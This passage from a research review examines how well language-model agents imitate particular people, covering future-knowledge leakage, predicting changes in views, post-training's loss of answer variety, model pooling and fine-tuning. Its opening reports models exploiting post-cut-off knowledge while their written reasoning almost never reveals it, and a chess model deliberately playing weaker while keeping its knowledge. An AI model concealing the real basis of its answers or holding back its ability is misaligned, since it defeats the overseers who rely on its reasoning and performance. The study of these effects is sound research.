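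Models with extra training in reasoning kept a larger advantage than the others. Yet almost 99% of their written reasoning didn't refer to anything after the cut-off date, so a reader couldn't have detected the leak. Seok and colleagues relied on a similar instruction in their simulation of the Fed, telling the model to forget the meeting.

Knowledge of published research can also make an agent look more human than it is. Peng and colleagues' agents showed a strong default effect (a tendency to stick with the preselected option) in a classic experiment but not in a new one, probably because they had learned the classic result from published work.

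An agent can know more than the person it imitates and still make the choices that person would make. Maia-2 is a chess model that predicts the moves of players at a chosen level. *Playing Dumb* (2026) found that the model kept its knowledge of chess concepts when it chose weaker moves, and that changing its internal workings could bring back stronger ones. Maia-2 isn't a language model, so this finding may not apply to language models.

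*HACHIMI-II* (2026) suggests using the model's extra knowledge instead of trying to suppress it, by having the model predict a pupil's answers rather than play the pupil. Suppose a pupil wrongly calculates the average speed of a journey by averaging the speeds of its two halves. To predict that mistake, the model has to know both the correct method and where this pupil goes wrong. A similar agent for an economist would need examples of that economist's mistakes, which published work may not include.

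Balog and Bakken instead limited how much of the text the model could use. The model first extracted a few statements and then answered only from those, which brought its scores closer to the pupils'. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) proposes a second model that estimates whether a person would know a fact and blocks the answer if not. The paper describes this as work in progress.

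### Knowing the views but not what would change them

Suppose Holm and a colleague both say today that rates should rise, but if unemployment rises for a third month, Holm would switch to holding rates steady and her colleague wouldn't. An agent couldn't infer this difference from their current statements.

Li, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *HugAgent*, tested whether models can predict such changes. They interviewed 54 members of the public about healthcare, surveillance or zoning (rules on what people may build where). They also asked how each person's view would change under new conditions, for example if surveillance footage were kept for only two days. Models then used the interview to predict the person's current views and their answers under the new conditions:

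| | Current views | Views under new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The same people two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| Best model | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| Always the most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| Random guessing | 51.9% | 43.1% |

A prediction of a changed rating counted as correct if it was close enough, for example within two points on a ten-point scale. The best model scored about 7 percentage points below people's own consistency on current views and 17 points below it on views under new conditions.

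The models' main mistake was predicting that people's views would not change. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right only 49% of the time about whether a person's view would change, but 89% of the time about the direction of change. Longer interviews seemed to help the models predict current views, but their accuracy on changes stayed within a point of where it started.

Retrieval made predictions worse when it replaced the interview. One Qwen model predicted 59% of the changed views from the whole interview but only 52% from the five exchanges that best matched the question. A search by topic can evidently miss the remark that shows what would change someone's mind. The model predicted 60% when it had both the whole interview and the five exchanges.

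What the models learned about a person didn't carry over to other subjects. GPT-4o predicted 63% of the changed views when it had the person's interview on the same subject. Accuracy fell to 45% with that person's interview on a different subject, 40% with only demographic facts, and 39% with somebody else's interview.

The human benchmark is rough because it rests on 13 people, and participants described their reactions to imaginary changes, which may differ from their reactions to real ones. Specialists might also be easier to predict. Central bankers, for example, often explain publicly what would justify an interest rate cut, and an agent that retrieved such an explanation could use the stated rule. If agents with this material predicted changes in views as well as they predict current views, the problem would be missing material rather than how models use it.

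### Training that rewards one good answer

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In the first, the model learns to continue a wide variety of human writing. In the second, often called alignment or post-training, it learns to give answers that people rate as helpful and appropriate.

*SimBench* (2025) explains why the second stage could reduce disagreement. In the first stage, a model does badly if it gives a low probability to something people often write, so it has to give minority views some probability. In the second, it can do well by always giving the answer that raters like best. In the paper's tests, the second stage made models match people better on questions where most people agreed and worse on questions where they were divided.

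Some developers release a model both before and after this training, so the two versions can be compared directly. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) asked both versions of Qwen3-14B the same 200 questions, ten times each. The average number of distinct answers per question fell from 9.3 before the training to 3.6 after it. But the study sorted answers by their wording, so two phrasings of the same opinion could count as different answers. The questions also had correct answers, so some of the answers that disappeared were probably wrong.

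Opinion questions are a fairer test. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) gave three pairs of models 59 questions from an American survey about the economy. When the models answered as individual members of the public, the earlier versions came closer to the real distribution of answers in every comparison. They shrank the differences between groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, to about 70% of their real size, while the later versions roughly doubled them. Post-training therefore seems to reduce variety within groups and exaggerate the differences between them.

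The later versions still contained information about how people disagree. When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked directly what percentage of people would choose each option, those versions were usually more accurate than the earlier ones. A builder who wants the spread of opinion in a profession could ask for the percentages instead of simulating its members one by one, though this wouldn't show who holds which view.

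Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found a similar divide in decisions. They compared the earlier and later versions of models, in 120 pairs, on 10,050 choices that people made in games with several rounds, such as bargaining. The earlier version predicted people's choices better in 213 comparisons and the later version in 22. Telling the models to act as an expert player didn't close the gap. But the later versions did better on one-round games, on simple lotteries and in the first round of the longer games. They seem to predict textbook behaviour well but miss how people retaliate or return favours once they have a history with each other, as members of a real committee do.

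*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) provides the clearest comparison with specialists. It put 885 questions from a poll of leading academic economists to 15 models. The economists chose "strongly agree" 13.1% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the models. The models also matched the economists' most common answer less often on questions that divided the profession.

Neither result proves that post-training caused the departures. On a divided question, a real economist would often miss the most common answer too. Each model answered once as an unnamed expert, and a summary of a profession's view will be milder than the views of its boldest members. But the models' written reasons often showed more conviction than the options they chose, which suggests that they answered cautiously. Gürdal and Torul attribute this caution to alignment but didn't test any model before alignment training.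 Outsiders can't run that test on the leading companies' newest models because the companies don't release the earlier versions.

### How much the remedies help

Adding material about a person helps a little. In Peng and colleagues' studies, replacing demographic facts with the full record raised the share of personal variation that the agents explained from 2.2% to 4.4%. Ahn and colleagues show that high accuracy scores can be misleading. Their agents, built from survey records, scored 89.0%, but using the average answer to each question for everyone scored 92.6%. Park and colleagues' interviews look more successful than Peng and colleagues' records, since the resulting agents were 85% as accurate as people's own repeated answers on a similar test. But judging the interviews would require the same comparison with average answers on that survey.

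A person's own past answers are much more useful. An earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of people's particular responses, compared with the agents' 10%. No such answer exists for a new question, but some specialists face nearly the same question repeatedly. A Fed policymaker votes on interest rates eight times a year, so an agent could use past votes and the economic figures at the time. But past decisions don't always help. In *TASTE*, examples of researchers' earlier preferences raised one model's score and lowered another's.

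Lorenz and Fritz found that mixing base models produces more disagreement than mixing personas. Even so, mixing models may not cancel many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models make similar mistakes, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When several models missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

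The result was even worse on the Fermi problems, where pooling 15 models barely changed the bias. If the models' biases had been independent, pooling would have made the bias almost four times smaller. Mixing models is also an unreliable way to reproduce disagreement between experts, because two companies' models needn't differ in the way two economists do.

The most effective way to restore variety to a model's answers is to train it further on people's answers. In *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025), people estimated how likely certain targets were to be protected by security. The original model's estimates clustered between 30% and 50%, but after training on a small sample of human answers, its estimates were spread out much like people's.

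Ahn and colleagues looked at whether the extra variety belonged to the right people. They used a version of GPT-4.1 that Peng and colleagues had trained on participants' earlier answers:

| | Before further training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the agents' answers, relative to people's | 63% | 93% |
| Variation explained by predicting particular responses | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Correlation between the agents' and people's average answers | 0.77 | 0.59 |

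After training, the agents varied almost as much as people did, but each imitated its own person less well, so measuring only the variation would have made the training look successful.

Training can also seem more effective than it is if the test cases resemble the training cases. Ahn and colleagues examined another model, trained on the results of 170 social science experiments. It explained 7.6% of the variation between people in those experiments but only 0.7% in 40 others, where an ordinary model without this training explained 1.8%. The builder of an agent trained on a judge's rulings should therefore hold back whole areas of law for testing, as well as individual cases.
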